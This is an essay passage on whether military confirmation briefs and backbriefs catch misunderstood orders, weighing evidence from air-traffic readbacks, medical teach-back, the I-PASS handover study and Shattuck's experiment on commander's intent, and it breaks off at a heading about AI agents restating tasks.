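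Something similar happened to the Army's concept briefs in Iraq and Afghanistan. A concept of operations, or "CONOP", was originally one part of an order, but it became a set of slides that a unit sent up the chain of command to get permission for a mission. Doherty (2012), in *Failing to Plan is Planning to Fail*, surveyed 61 graduates of the Army's course for infantry and armour captains. They reported an average wait for approval of 36 hours for one category of mission and 89 hours for another. Nearly 70 percent said that writing these briefs and getting them approved took time they would normally have spent planning, and about 71 percent believed that the delays had let the enemy escape or prepare. These findings rest on the captains' recollections and beliefs, and Doherty was arguing for the Army to abolish the format.

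A reader who had served in the 173rd Airborne Brigade and the Ranger Regiment defended the use of slides in a comment below the article. He argued that one slide could show a communications plan that would fill a page of text, and that scattered platoons which could not gather for a rehearsal needed a common picture to work from. He blamed the Army for turning a useful tool into a bureaucratic one. Doherty replied that a set of slides containing everything an order should contain was an order, and he did not object to that. Another reader remembered breaking off preparations for a raid in Iraq to drive two miles to the laptop that held the slides, because headquarters wanted four target reference points added. He lost half an hour and saw no use for the points on that raid.

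Both men complain about units having to ask permission before they can act. A backbrief on a mission already ordered need not cause delay, because the subordinate can go on preparing unless the superior objects. If the superior demands slides or tells the unit to wait for approval, the backbrief creates the problems that Doherty describes.

Some officers want to save time by shortening the order. In *Planning to Fail*, a prize-winning 2025 essay, Gortner, a Marine platoon commander, says companies and smaller units should work from a single page, written in 30 minutes and delivered in 15. His best example is the 81-word order that Colonel Joseph Dunford gave by radio near Nasiriyah in March 2003, which sent more than 5,000 Marines and 1,000 vehicles into an attack. Gortner says such orders depend on competent leaders and units that have trained together. They also suit a confirmation brief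 well, because a commander who leaves so much unsaid has more reason to check what his listeners have assumed, and they can restate 81 words in under a minute.

Another way is to let subordinates help write the order. Hilliard, Krippel and Moore describe a company commander who, after the battalion's briefing, worked out the specified and implied tasks with his platoon leaders. Each platoon leader then wrote part of the company order. They had practised this before they arrived, and it took a fraction of the usual time. A platoon leader who has helped identify the implied tasks has less need to prove he understands them.

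### Hearing a plan without taking it over

Under mission command, subordinates choose the method, but a backbrief requires them to present it to a superior who can change it. The superior is usually more experienced and almost always has a preference. Each change may be small and sensible, but after enough of them the subordinates are carrying out the superior's plan, and next time they will probably propose whatever seems likely to be approved. Doherty saw this happen with concept briefs, which he says officers often wrote to win approval even where the information was not completely accurate. A commander who hears a plan written for approval learns little about what subordinates really think.

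Liu lists the confirmation brief among the practices that suffocate initiative in the Marine Corps. Mullen, then the general in charge of Marine training and education, made a broader complaint in *Reinvigorating Maneuver Warfare* (2020). He wrote that growing demands for reports, together with more directive control, make subordinates feel distrusted and therefore reluctant to act on intent. He was writing about reporting in general, but a backbrief is another time when a subordinate must account for himself.

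The effect of a brief depends largely on what the superior compares the plan with. In *Mission Command*, a review of research on intent, the Canadian defence scientist Stewart (2009) distinguishes between asking whether the subordinate's decision falls within the bounds of the intent and asking whether it matches what the superior would have done. Stewart grants that people who would all decide alike are easier to coordinate. But requiring a match may suppress the subordinate's creativity, which is much of the reason for letting the subordinate choose the method.

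Some of the studies Stewart reviews suggest that American commanders may lean towards matching. In 35 intent statements from U.S. Army exercises, more than a third of the content described the plan itself, which appears elsewhere in the order, and eight statements gave the goals of higher headquarters. In a separate survey, 30 British and 30 American officers chose what mattered most to them as commanders. Over 80 percent of the British chose the higher commander's intent and none chose the task, while 40 percent of the Americans chose the intent and roughly 30 percent the task. Stewart calls his reading of these results speculative. The exercises also did not simulate any headquarters above the brigade, which may be why so few statements gave the goals of higher headquarters.

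Other officers think the fear of micromanagement has gone too far. The Field Grade Leader's *Better Science = Better Art* argues that a detailed order with marked boundaries and a timetable helps subordinates plan and does not interfere with mission command. Lamb's *The Micromanagement Myth and Mission Command* (2020) makes a related argument about higher levels, that exaggerated stories of civilian meddling have weakened oversight of military operations.

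Pitts gives an example of too little control. He watched a British battle group whose commander gave an order that stated only his intent. Both tank companies attacked hard and stayed within that intent, but they advanced on a wide front where neither could support the other, which at times let the enemy defeat them one after the other. The enemy also destroyed the mechanized infantry that followed. If the commander had heard each company's plan and asked only whether it fell within his intent, he would have approved both.

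A superior at a backbrief therefore needs to ask both how the plans fit together and whether each serves the purpose. Pitts offers a workable rule for how much the headquarters should plan. If only one subordinate is involved between two points on the map, the headquarters should let that subordinate plan what happens there. If two are involved, it should set whatever times, places and boundaries keep them from interfering with each other, which Pitts does not count as micromanaging.

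The battalion commander in the imaginary mill bridge example followed this rule. If he had told B Company's platoon to wade across downstream because he liked the bank better there, he would have been planning the company's attack. He could have asked why the company commander preferred to cross upstream, and accepted a reasonable answer.

The officers on both sides argue mainly from experience. None compares initiative in units that hold backbriefs with initiative in units that do not, so it remains uncertain how often a superior who starts by asking questions ends up taking over the subordinate's plan. The risk is probably greatest when the superior has plenty of time and a detailed plan of his own, and when the subordinate needs permission to proceed.

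### When a brief is worth its cost

A rough test brings together how much a brief finds and how much time it takes. A brief pays for itself when

q × d × L > c

where q is the chance that the subordinate has misunderstood the order, d is the chance that the brief detects the misunderstanding if there is one, L is the loss that detecting it avoids, and c is the cost of the brief. The left side is the average saving per brief. L and c must be in the same unit, such as person-hours.

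As an invented example, suppose a confirmation brief takes five minutes and involves six people, so c is half a person-hour. It detects half of all misunderstandings, so d is 0.5, and each one detected would have wasted ten person-hours of planning. The expected time saved equals the time spent when q × 0.5 × 10 = 0.5, or q = 0.1. The brief is therefore worth holding if subordinates misunderstand more than one order in ten.

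If seven people spend an hour on backbriefs and d and L stay the same, the meeting takes seven person-hours, and q would have to be 1.4 to break even. A probability cannot exceed 1, so on these numbers the longer meeting takes more time on average than it saves. If the misunderstanding would ruin an operation and waste 200 person-hours, the break-even value of q falls to 0.07. A commander can therefore justify a long backbrief before a river crossing, but not before a routine supply run.

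The formula also shows why a second check is worth less than the first. If subordinates misunderstand one order in five and the confirmation brief catches half of these cases, only one order in ten is still misunderstood by the time of the backbrief. The backbrief is worth doing only if it catches enough of these remaining misunderstandings and of the faults in the plan that arose after the confirmation brief.

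The formula allows for only one misunderstanding, but an order can be misunderstood in several ways, each with its own likelihood and chance of detection. The battalion commander at the mill bridge had a good chance of hearing about the blocked road and almost none of hearing about the fuel tankers. The formula also counts every hour equally, although an hour matters far more to a company commander who has three than to one who has thirty. Nor can it include deaths, because they cannot be converted into person-hours.

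A brief can help even when everyone has understood the order. The commander may discover a mistake in the order, and subordinates who hear one another can arrange support on the spot. But briefs can also do harm. A superior may wrongly correct a sound plan, or gradually make a subordinate less willing to decide alone. And if a brief goes smoothly, everyone may skip the rehearsal that would have found the remaining fault.

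Commanders can estimate c with a watch and make a fair guess at L. They have much less evidence for estimating q, and these officers' accounts don't measure d, the share of misunderstandings that a restatement reveals.

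## Does restating an instruction reveal a misunderstanding?

Few controlled trials measure how many misunderstandings a military brief reveals. One experiment with army battalions instead tested whether officers still acted as their commander intended after the situation had changed. Aviation and medicine offer better measurements, because tapes record what controllers and pilots said to each other, and hospitals can count the errors that follow a conversation.

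A restatement reveals a misunderstanding only if the mistake shows in what the listener says and the superior then notices it. The share of misunderstandings that a brief detects, d in the break-even formula, is therefore

d = s × n

where s is the chance that a mistake shows in the restatement, and n is the chance that the superior notices a mistake that shows. If half of all mistakes show and the superior notices 60 percent of those, d is 0.3. The invented five-minute confirmation brief, which assumed that d was 0.5, would then pay for itself only if subordinates misunderstood more than one order in six, instead of one in ten. Aviation researchers have measured something close to n. Measuring s is much harder, because a listener who has misunderstood but restates the instruction correctly sounds just like one who has understood.

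### Controllers and pilots

A controller gives a pilot a clearance, which is an instruction such as a new altitude, heading or radio frequency. The pilot repeats it and adds the aircraft's call sign. The controller compares this readback with the clearance, corrects any difference, and then watches the aircraft to see that it complies (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017, *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition*). Researchers call a mistake in the pilot's repetition a readback error, and the controller's failure to catch or correct it a hearback error.

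A former controller and three pilots reviewed 47 hours of tape for *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993). The tapes came from eight American centers that handle aircraft between airports. Pilots made 27 readback errors in response to 3,576 clearances, and controllers missed three of those errors. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) repeated the analysis for approach control, which guides aircraft into and out of busy airports. Controllers there missed 32 of 81 readback errors.

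Later studies found far more errors, mainly because they counted differently. *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2006) found errors in 6 percent of readbacks at five of the busiest approach facilities. In one example of an error, a pilot told to slow to 210 knots until a point called DEPOT answers "two ten til DEPOT". The answer leaves out "knots", but no controller would misunderstand it. More lenient scoring lowered the rate to 1.3 percent. *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009) separated omissions from mistakes. Two thirds of readbacks only left something out, nearly always a word such as "point" or "thousand", while 4 percent got something wrong.

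| Study | Setting | Sample | Readback errors | Missed by the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardosi, 1993 | Between airports | 3,576 clearances | 27 (0.8%) | 3 of 27 (11%) |
| Cardosi and colleagues, 1996 | Approach | 9,409 messages | 81 (0.9%) | 32 of 81 (40%) |
| Prinzo and colleagues, 2006 | Approach | 11,159 transmissions | 688 (6.2%) | – |
| Prinzo and colleagues, 2009 | Between airports | 3,799 readbacks | 151 (4.0%) | – |

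Chen and colleagues cite a study of approach control in which the readback error rate was 6 percent and controllers left 92 percent of the errors uncorrected. Prinzo and colleagues suggest that controllers may save their corrections for errors that could affect safety or the flow of traffic, which a missing "knots" does not, so the low correction rate doesn't prove inattention. The two earlier studies are a better guide to n because they counted only readbacks that differed in substance from the clearance. Their estimates are 0.89 between airports and 0.60 on approach. The first rests on only 27 errors, so three more misses would have doubled the failure rate.

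On approach, controllers missed 16 of 29 wrong headings but only 3 of 14 wrong altitudes. Cardosi and colleagues suggest that a wrong altitude or frequency stands out because controllers assign the same ones all day, whereas a heading could be almost anything. Similarly, a commander would notice a wrong hour for the main attack sooner than a wrong hour for one platoon's move to a side road.

People also tend to hear what they expect to hear, and a controller expects to hear the clearance. In one exchange that Cardosi transcribes, a controller told a pilot to keep to 200 knots and gave a pressure setting for the altimeter. The pilot read back 300 knots and a wrong setting. The controller corrected the setting, which came last, but missed the speed. Cardosi adds that a busy controller may already be thinking about the next clearance while the pilot reads back the last one. But some pilots who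 are unsure of a clearance read back their best guess and trust the controller to catch any mistake. If the controller misses it, the pilot takes the silence as confirmation and becomes more confident of the wrong instruction.

Few of these failures lead to accidents. Chen and colleagues estimate that American airports have one runway incursion, in which an aircraft is on a runway without permission, for about every 163,000 readback errors that tower controllers miss. The estimate depends on rough assumptions, such as one readback error per hour on each frequency, but even a large correction would leave the risk tiny. Sometimes the pilot has misspoken but does the right thing anyway, or the controller sees the aircraft turning the wrong way and steps in. A battalion commander, by contrast, may not find out for an hour that a company has set off towards the wrong bridge at night.

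The tapes reveal much less about s, because the analysts could compare only what the controller said with what the pilot read back. One pilot read back the right frequency and then dialled the wrong one, which the analysts knew only because the pilot called back to ask for it again. In another exchange, a pilot correctly read back a turn and a descent that the controller had given to a different aircraft of the same airline.

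A more serious case occurred at Tokyo's Haneda airport in January 2024, when a Coast Guard aircraft moved onto a runway where an airliner was landing. Five of the six people in the Coast Guard aircraft died. The crew had mistaken their place in the departure sequence for permission to enter the runway, according to Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *SCOPE*. The controller had told them that they were number one and should taxi to a holding point short of the runway. In the radio transcript published by Japan's transport ministry, they repeat both parts accurately, so the readback gave the controller nothing to correct.

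Software can help controllers notice readback errors. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023) describes a system that detected 81 percent of readback errors in recordings from Icelandic airspace. The program that Deng and colleagues built around a large language model classified readbacks with 91 percent accuracy on partly artificial data. Such a program isn't distracted by the next clearance and could raise n considerably. But it only compares what the pilot said with what the controller said, so it would have accepted the readback at Haneda.

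A readback resembles a military brief in that a person with authority gives an instruction to someone who will carry it out elsewhere, often under time pressure, and has one chance to hear a mistake. But a clearance is much shorter than an operation order. On approach, 59 percent of messages contained only one or two pieces of information, and messages with four or more made up about a quarter of readbacks but produced about half of the errors. A clearance also seldom includes a purpose, so the aviation figures apply mainly to misheard details. A commander checking a restated order has far more to compare than a controller does, though the commander can usually stop and ask questions.

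### Patients and doctors

Teach-back is closer to a confirmation brief, because the patient explains the treatment in their own words. The systematic review *Teach-back* defines it as a cycle in which the clinician explains something, the patient explains it back or demonstrates it, and the clinician clears up any misunderstanding and checks again. The second check is easy to leave out, but without it, an officer who corrects a subordinate and hears "yes, sir" still doesn't know whether the subordinate has understood.

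Several studies report that patients understand more after teach-back, but most of those discussed here changed other things too. In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Hospitalization and Post-Discharge Needs*, doctors gave patients leaving hospital a one-page summary and went through it aloud, using teach-back to check understanding. Understanding improved significantly, most of all for changes in medication, but a clear written summary alone might have produced much of that improvement. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, a review, describes a study of 276 patients with heart failure, who also received other education and help with planning their care. Patients who had more teaching time remembered significantly more, so the extra time may have mattered as much as the method. The *Teach-back* review excluded such combined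 programmes unless it could separate the effect of teach-back.

Even a study of teach-back alone doesn't necessarily measure how many misunderstandings it reveals. In *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information*, Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues (2020) compared recall in patients discharged from a Dutch emergency department with and without teach-back. This is a sensible test of whether teach-back helps patients, but they may remember more because the doctor corrected a mistake or simply because saying something aloud aids memory. A commander would welcome either benefit, but only the first shows that restating an instruction reveals misunderstandings. To measure it, researchers would have to find out independently what each patient believed before the teach-back, then count how many wrong beliefs it revealed.

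The review of surgical consent also describes a study in which trainee doctors believed they used teach-back 60 percent of the time but actually used it 2.5 percent of the time. After training, they used it 53 percent of the time. Officers who say they always ask for a confirmation brief may be just as mistaken.

Teach-back is probably more productive with patients than backbriefs are with company commanders, because patients have more to misunderstand. They have no medical training, may be ill or frightened, and often don't know the words the doctor uses. They also have less reason to hide a misunderstanding. A company commander who restates an order badly does so in front of a superior who will write their performance report, often with rivals listening.

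### The I-PASS study

The largest study of this kind concerns handovers, in which a hospital doctor going off duty passes patients to another doctor. I-PASS is a fixed order for that conversation. The departing doctor describes how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what needs doing and says what might go wrong. The last step, "synthesis by receiver", resembles a confirmation brief because the doctor taking over summarises what they have heard.

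*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) describes the introduction of I-PASS for trainee doctors in the children's wards of nine North American hospitals. The researchers counted errors across 10,740 admissions, for six months before the change and six months after it, at the same time of year. Medical errors fell by 23 percent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Cases of harm to patients from preventable errors fell by 30 percent, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions. Handoff conversations took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after the change.

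The hospitals had no control group over the same period, so something else could have caused the improvement. But harm that no one could have prevented hardly changed, from 3.0 to 2.8 cases per 100 admissions. If the wards had been admitting healthier children, that figure would probably have fallen too. The nurses who collected the reports knew whether the programme had started, but the doctors who decided what counted as an error did not.

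However, the receiver's summary was only one step in one of the programme's seven parts. Trainees also attended a two-hour workshop and an hour of role-playing, senior doctors watched them and gave feedback, and the hospitals put up posters. Written handovers improved as well. Starmer and colleagues say they cannot tell which elements mattered most. The results from individual hospitals are another reason for caution about the summary's effect. Receivers summarised significantly more often at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. At two of the other three, the error rate rose, though not significantly. Medication errors, the most common kind, did not change significantly either, although a summary should catch mistakes such as a misheard dose.

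When orthopaedic surgeons adopted I-PASS, their handovers improved, but readmissions and several complications did not change significantly. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 electronic handovers and found that eight of nine elements had improved 18 months later. That study was much smaller, and readmissions and complications have many causes besides a poor handover.

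I-PASS is the closest of these cases to a military brief. Both people are professionals with a shared vocabulary, and the receiver will soon have to act on the information without the other. I-PASS is good evidence that a routine for handing over information can prevent harm while adding almost no time, and that a summary by the receiver fits easily into it, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the summary.

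### Repetition, paraphrase and a stated plan

A pilot's repetition of an instruction mainly tests whether the pilot heard it. A patient's explanation in their own words tests whether they understood it, and a plan tests whether the listener can apply what they understood. To compare the three, suppose a doctor prescribes a new blood pressure tablet and tells the patient to take one each morning. The doctor means it to replace the white tablet the patient already takes but forgets to say so, and the patient assumes that the new tablet is an addition.

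If the doctor asks the patient to repeat the instruction, the patient correctly says, "One each morning." If the doctor asks for an explanation, the patient might say, "It's to bring my blood pressure down, and I have it when I get up." That is also correct, and it shows that the patient knows what the tablet is for. The mistake comes out only if the doctor asks what the patient will do tomorrow. The patient then says, "I'll have it at breakfast with my white one," and the doctor realises what is missing.

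These three answers correspond to the readback, the confirmation brief and the backbrief. The more of the answer the listener has to supply, the more chances a misunderstanding has to show, so s should rise. But the answer also becomes harder to judge than a heading, which a controller can check digit by digit. Chen and colleagues looked at 150 exchanges at New York's Kennedy airport and found that even pilots often reorder and reword what they read back. In one exchange, a controller told a pilot to follow another aircraft, cross runway 31 left and listen on the tower's frequency. The pilot said he would follow the other aircraft "down kilo", a taxiway, towards another runway, but didn't mention the crossing. The controller accepted this, presumably because the route implied the crossing. He was probably right, but he had to fill in the gap himself, and a superior who does the same may assume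 an understanding that the subordinate doesn't have.

This makes expectation a greater danger in a brief than in a readback. A commander who knows what the order means will tend to hear that meaning in any reasonable paraphrase. "We'll keep the bridge secure" sounds right whether the speaker means to keep it open or to block it. The subordinate has expectations too. The B Company commander in the mill bridge example had spent a week stopping enemy vehicles and took the new order for more of the same. Cardosi and colleagues note that expectation helps pilots hear and remember a routine instruction but misleads them when the instruction is unusual. A commander can therefore ask first about whatever in the order differs from what the unit has been doing. If the B Company commander had been asked how tonight's task differed from last week's, he would almost certainly have realized that he didn't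 know.

Someone can also state a correct plan and still misunderstand the instruction, as with the fuel tankers at the mill bridge. Suppose the patient agrees to stop the white tablet but thinks the new ones are a course, like antibiotics, that ends when the box is empty. Nothing he plans to do tomorrow depends on that belief, so the doctor won't hear about it unless she asks what he will do when he runs out.

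## Does the understanding hold when the situation changes?

In a backbrief, a subordinate explains what the unit will do if events go roughly as the order assumes. Commanders write the intent for situations where events go differently, such as when the bridge is down or the enemy is somewhere unexpected, and the subordinate has to choose a new course alone. A commander who has heard a good plan may still not know what the subordinate would do in those situations.

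Lawrence Shattuck, a lieutenant colonel who taught behavioural science at West Point, tested this with four American battalions. He described the experiment in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* (2000), published in Military Review, the U.S. Army's professional journal. *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) gives more detail about the method.

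### The experiment

Two of the battalions were armoured, one was mechanized infantry and one was a cavalry squadron. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. He and his staff had a week to write the battalion's order, including a statement of intent. They issued the order to four company commanders, who had another week to write their own orders before briefing them back to him. The battalion commanders knew that Shattuck was studying intent, but the company commanders thought they were practising writing orders.

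An investigator read the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In the first, something stopped the companies from carrying out their task, but they could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted. In the second, they had completed their task easily and had to decide what to do next. According to Shattuck, the battalion commander's intent statement contained enough information to guide the decision in both cases.

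Each battalion commander first said how he expected his company commanders to respond to a set of reports. The company commanders then received those reports and were filmed thinking aloud as they decided what to do. The battalion commander watched the recordings and judged whether each response matched the one he had expected. Sixteen company commanders responded to two reports each, for a total of 32 episodes.

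The battalion commanders judged that 17 of the 32 responses matched their intent, or 53 percent. Shattuck discounted six of these. In three, the company commander had decided to stay where he was, as the battalion commander wanted, but only because he had misinterpreted his information. In the other three, the battalion commander had accepted a response substantially different from his own because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches, or 34 percent.

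| Result | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Match that Shattuck accepted | 11 |
| Match by coincidence | 3 |
| Different response that the battalion commander accepted | 3 |
| Response that the battalion commander rejected as a match | 15 |

The three coincidences could be identified only because the company commanders had explained their reasoning. If they had just said "I'd stay put", nobody could have told a sound decision from a lucky one. A commander who hears the right answer in a brief can learn more by asking how the subordinate reached it.

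The battalion commanders had already recorded their own answers and could watch each response on tape, but they identified only 15 of the 21 episodes (71 percent) that Shattuck finally counted as mismatches. That percentage falls between the shares of readback errors that Cardosi's controllers caught in two settings, on approach and in flight between airports. A commander at an ordinary backbrief has no tape and has seldom worked out an answer beforehand.

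All these percentages are rough. Even if the 32 episodes had been independent, a result of 11 would fit a true rate anywhere from about 20 to 52 percent. They were not independent, because each officer made two decisions and four officers worked from each battalion order, so a single unclear intent statement could have caused several mismatches.

### What the company commanders did

The company commanders who matched their battalion commander's intent began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the intent statement and to procedures in the battalion's order, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting.

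Those who did not match it generally did not mention the intent statement. One decided to move his company to a new position when there was no time to get there, so the enemy would have hit its flank on the way. A few would not act until they had more information. Some did not take into account reports of enemy units in front of them. Others kept to their assigned mission even though a major event on a neighbouring part of the battlefield threatened the purpose of the whole operation.

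Some of these officers may have understood the intent but failed to achieve it, for example because they misjudged how long a move would take. The 34 percent figure therefore reflects tactical skill and nerve as well as understanding, and a better restatement of the order would have corrected only part of the problem.

Shattuck and Woods compare such failures with two kinds of error that an earlier study found among nuclear power plant operators. Some operators kept following the rules when circumstances required them to adapt, while others adapted without knowing enough to do it well. The company commanders who would not leave their assigned mission made the first error, and the one who moved without enough time made something like the second. A battalion commander who tries to correct the first error by urging everyone to show more initiative may cause more of the second.

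In some episodes the two commanders disagreed about the meaning of a military term. Shattuck's example is "delay", though he does not say how their definitions differed. In American usage, a unit that delays gives up ground slowly to gain time and tries to avoid being pinned down. Suppose a company commander thinks it means holding his position for as long as he can. He and his superior could use the word throughout the order and both briefs without noticing the difference, because the company starts in the same place either way. They would discover it when the enemy attacked in strength and the company did not pull back.

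The company commanders had worked for their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and Shattuck found no sign that those who had served longer matched the intent more often. With only 16 officers, he could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the result is a reason to do the check even with a subordinate who has served under the commander for a long time. It also fits awkwardly with Shattuck's advice that commanders explain their reasoning and talk with subordinates often, on and off duty, until the subordinates learn how they think. If subordinates can learn this, they apparently need more than time serving together.

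### What counts as a match

The battalion commanders compared each response with the one they had proposed themselves. Stewart objects that this tests only whether a decision matches the superior's, not whether it falls within the intent. He suggests that in the three "right lines" episodes the battalion commanders may have recognised a different but acceptable solution. Some of the 15 responses they rejected may have been acceptable too.

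The success rate depends heavily on the scoring. If the three "right lines" responses count as successes, the total rises from 11 to 14 of 32, or 44 percent. If all 15 rejected responses were also within the intent, it would be 29, or 91 percent. The true figure must be lower, because the company caught on the move would have failed by any standard. But the experiment cannot show how often the company commanders would have done something their superior would have regretted.

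Shattuck wrote that subordinates should respond as their senior commander would if he could see the situation through their eyes. His reason was that units that decide separately may each do something reasonable and still fail to help one another, so it is useful if neighbouring units can predict each other's choices. He illustrated this with Israel's 1956 campaign in Sinai. General Moshe Dayan gave his brigade commanders great freedom in how they reached the Suez Canal, and on one occasion a whole brigade watched while two others fought for an objective.

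Stewart's standard is still better under mission command, but a repeat of the experiment could easily use both standards. Shattuck had former battalion commanders watch the tapes as neutral observers. In a repeat, such observers could judge whether each response served the intent and whether it would have interfered with a neighbouring unit.

### What the briefs contributed

All 16 company commanders had briefed their orders back before they saw the situation reports. They also had a week to study the battalion's order, far longer than most company commanders get in the field. Even so, the battalion commanders judged that nearly half the responses to the reports differed from what they expected. A superior can evidently hear a subordinate's whole plan and still disagree with what the subordinate does once the plan no longer fits the situation.

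The briefs may still have helped. Shattuck had no group of company commanders who skipped them, so nobody knows how often such a group would have matched. He also does not report what the battalion commanders corrected during the briefs, or whether they were satisfied with the plans they heard. Some of the later mismatches may have started as unnoticed differences over the original plan. A researcher could measure the effect of the briefs by having half the company commanders brief back while the other half spend the same time rereading the order, and then giving everyone the same reports.

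Shattuck and Woods suggest why agreement on a plan might not last. An order in effect tells a unit to carry out a certain procedure at a certain time, assuming the situation will then be in a certain state. If it isn't, the procedure may no longer apply. Planners can prepare alternatives for obstacles they foresee, but to deal with an unforeseen one, the subordinate needs to know the range of solutions the commander would accept. The intent statement should describe that range.

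In the experiment, however, the intent statements often detailed the method, describing one path to the objective. A company commander could have restated such an intent perfectly and still not known what to do when that path was blocked.

In Shattuck's example from the National Training Center, a brigade commander wrote a long intent statement that told each unit what to do. At a briefing later in the exercise, one of his battalion commanders asked him to clarify the battalion's mission. Somewhat frustrated, the brigade commander told him which part had priority and added that another task force could not get through if he got it wrong. Shattuck thought this answer was arguably clearer than the brigade commander's carefully written statement. Because the battalion commander got the answer by asking a question, the example supports talking an order through.

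### Later experiments

Nobody appears to have repeated Shattuck's experiment with other battalions. The closest later study, *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent* (Winner, Freeman and colleagues, 2007), used a simulated law enforcement task. Participants ranked possible courses of action, and the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the commander's ranking and the subordinates'. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists are in the same order, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

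This measure gives credit for partial agreement, which Shattuck's did not. In the commonest version, for *m* options,

r = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (m × (m² − 1))

Suppose the subordinate ranks four options as the commander does, except that he swaps the first two. Two ranks differ by one place each, so the sum is 2 and r = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Shattuck's battalion commanders would probably have scored the same response as a mismatch, because the subordinate's first choice differed from theirs.

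Winner and colleagues found that when the mission changed unexpectedly, subordinates agreed more with their commander if the intent statement gave the values for setting priorities than if it prescribed specific actions. At the mill bridge, an instruction to use the northern ford if the bridge is blocked is useless when the ford is also flooded. A statement that getting the column across before daylight matters more than keeping the far bank would still help the company commander decide. The result supports Shattuck and Woods's explanation, though it concerns how the commander words the intent, not whether the subordinate restates it.

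Thomas, Pierce and colleagues (2007), in *Interpreting Commander's Intent*, used a different measure in a joint United States–Singapore exercise. They asked officers whether statements about the situation were true or false. They counted both the false statements officers accepted and the true ones they rejected, so they could distinguish people who knew the situation from people who tended to agree with whatever they read. The exercise did not test Shattuck's result, because officers can know every fact about a situation and still disagree about what to do.

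### Asking "what would you do if ...?"

Shattuck and Woods propose that superiors check understanding by placing the intent in hypothetical situations. A commander can do this by adding a question or two to the brief. Suppose that B Company's commander at the mill bridge had said only that he would keep the bridge secure. The battalion commander asks, "What will you do if the enemy blows it up before you arrive?" If the company commander thinks his purpose is to stop enemy vehicles, he will answer that the enemy has already achieved it. If he knows that the supply column has to cross, he will answer that he would look for a ford.

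The question works because it removes the task and leaves the purpose, as Shattuck's first situation report did. In his second report, the task was instead complete, and the question was what to do next. Asking B Company's commander what he would do once the last truck was across might have revealed the misunderstanding about the fuel tankers.

A commander has time for only a few such questions. If each has a chance *p* of exposing a particular misunderstanding, and the questions are independent, then the chance that at least one of *k* questions exposes it is

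s = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 0.2, one question exposes the misunderstanding 20 percent of the time, three expose it 49 percent and five 67 percent. These figures are optimistic, because one person tends to think of similar questions. The commander also won't ask about a danger that has never occurred to him. It would help to have somebody else write the questions, as Shattuck did.

Deciding on an answer before asking, as Shattuck's battalion commanders had to, would also help the commander avoid mistaking a plausible reply for the one he expected. But he might then treat his own answer as the only right one. If the subordinate's answer differs but serves the purpose, the commander has learned how the subordinate will act and can warn the neighbouring units.

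### Practising in advance

Units can also ask these questions in training, when they have more time. In 2000, Shattuck complained that Army schools had officers practise writing intent statements but gave them almost no practice in communicating, interpreting or acting on them. In his Military Review article, he turns the experiment into an exercise that a battalion or brigade can run itself.

The unit starts with an order from its higher headquarters. The commander and staff write their own order, and the subordinates write theirs and brief them back. The executive officer, who is the unit's second in command, then prepares three to five situation reports in which the plan has failed, or succeeded too well, but the intent still applies. The commander thinks aloud on video about what he would expect each subordinate to do, and each subordinate thinks aloud on video about what he would do.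 They then watch the recordings together, and the executive officer looks for the reasons the decisions differ, such as conflicting definitions, different attitudes to uncertainty or too much reliance on the written order.

Shattuck predicted that this would greatly improve how commanders and subordinates handle intent, if relations in the unit were healthy. The four battalion commanders in his experiment said they had learned a lot from it. He did not report retesting their company commanders to see whether they had improved.

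A later training study used a simpler method that needed no video. Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, aimed to teach implicit intent, their term for the expectations and limits that a commander does not state. Two commanders can issue identical intent statements but expect quite different things. Interviews with company leaders showed that many already made up "what if" questions for their soldiers in spare moments, but often asked one after another without discussing why an answer did or did not fit their intent.

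The researchers designed a folding card, small enough for a cargo pocket, that guides a leader through the exercise. The leader describes a situation, asks a "what if" question, hears what the subordinates would do and why, and then explains how their answers compare with the intent. The situation does not have to be tactical. In one sample scenario, a soldier returning from leave reports that he saw a comrade's wife flirting with other men. The leader asks what the subordinates would do if the comrade were about to go on leave.

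The study included 166 soldiers in 49 teams. Some were captains preparing to command companies. The researchers assigned them at random to small groups, each with a randomly chosen leader. Others came from operational units and worked in their existing teams where possible. After about 25 minutes of instruction, each team filled in questionnaires, discussed one tactical and one social scenario for 45 to 75 minutes, and answered a second set of questions.

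After the training, subordinates' answers matched their leader's significantly more closely, and their sense of belonging to the team and commitment to its task also rose significantly. Seventy percent said they had learned something about the leader's intent. Subordinates rated the training only mildly favourably, with averages of 3.67 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for usefulness. Those who felt they had learned about the leader's intent were more satisfied. Some leaders ran the discussion much better than others.

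These results are encouraging, but the study had no control group. Perhaps any hour of conversation with a new leader would have produced the same gain, especially in the teams the researchers had just formed. Orvis and colleagues also took their second measurements straight after the discussion, so they could not show how long the gain lasted. They built their measure of shared understanding for this study. It scored how closely subordinates' answers matched the leader's, so it is open to Stewart's objection. They also did not observe how the teams responded when a mission went wrong. They could have tested this with Shattuck's situation reports, giving them to half the teams before the training and to the other half after it.

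## Should an AI agent restate the task and propose a plan before acting?

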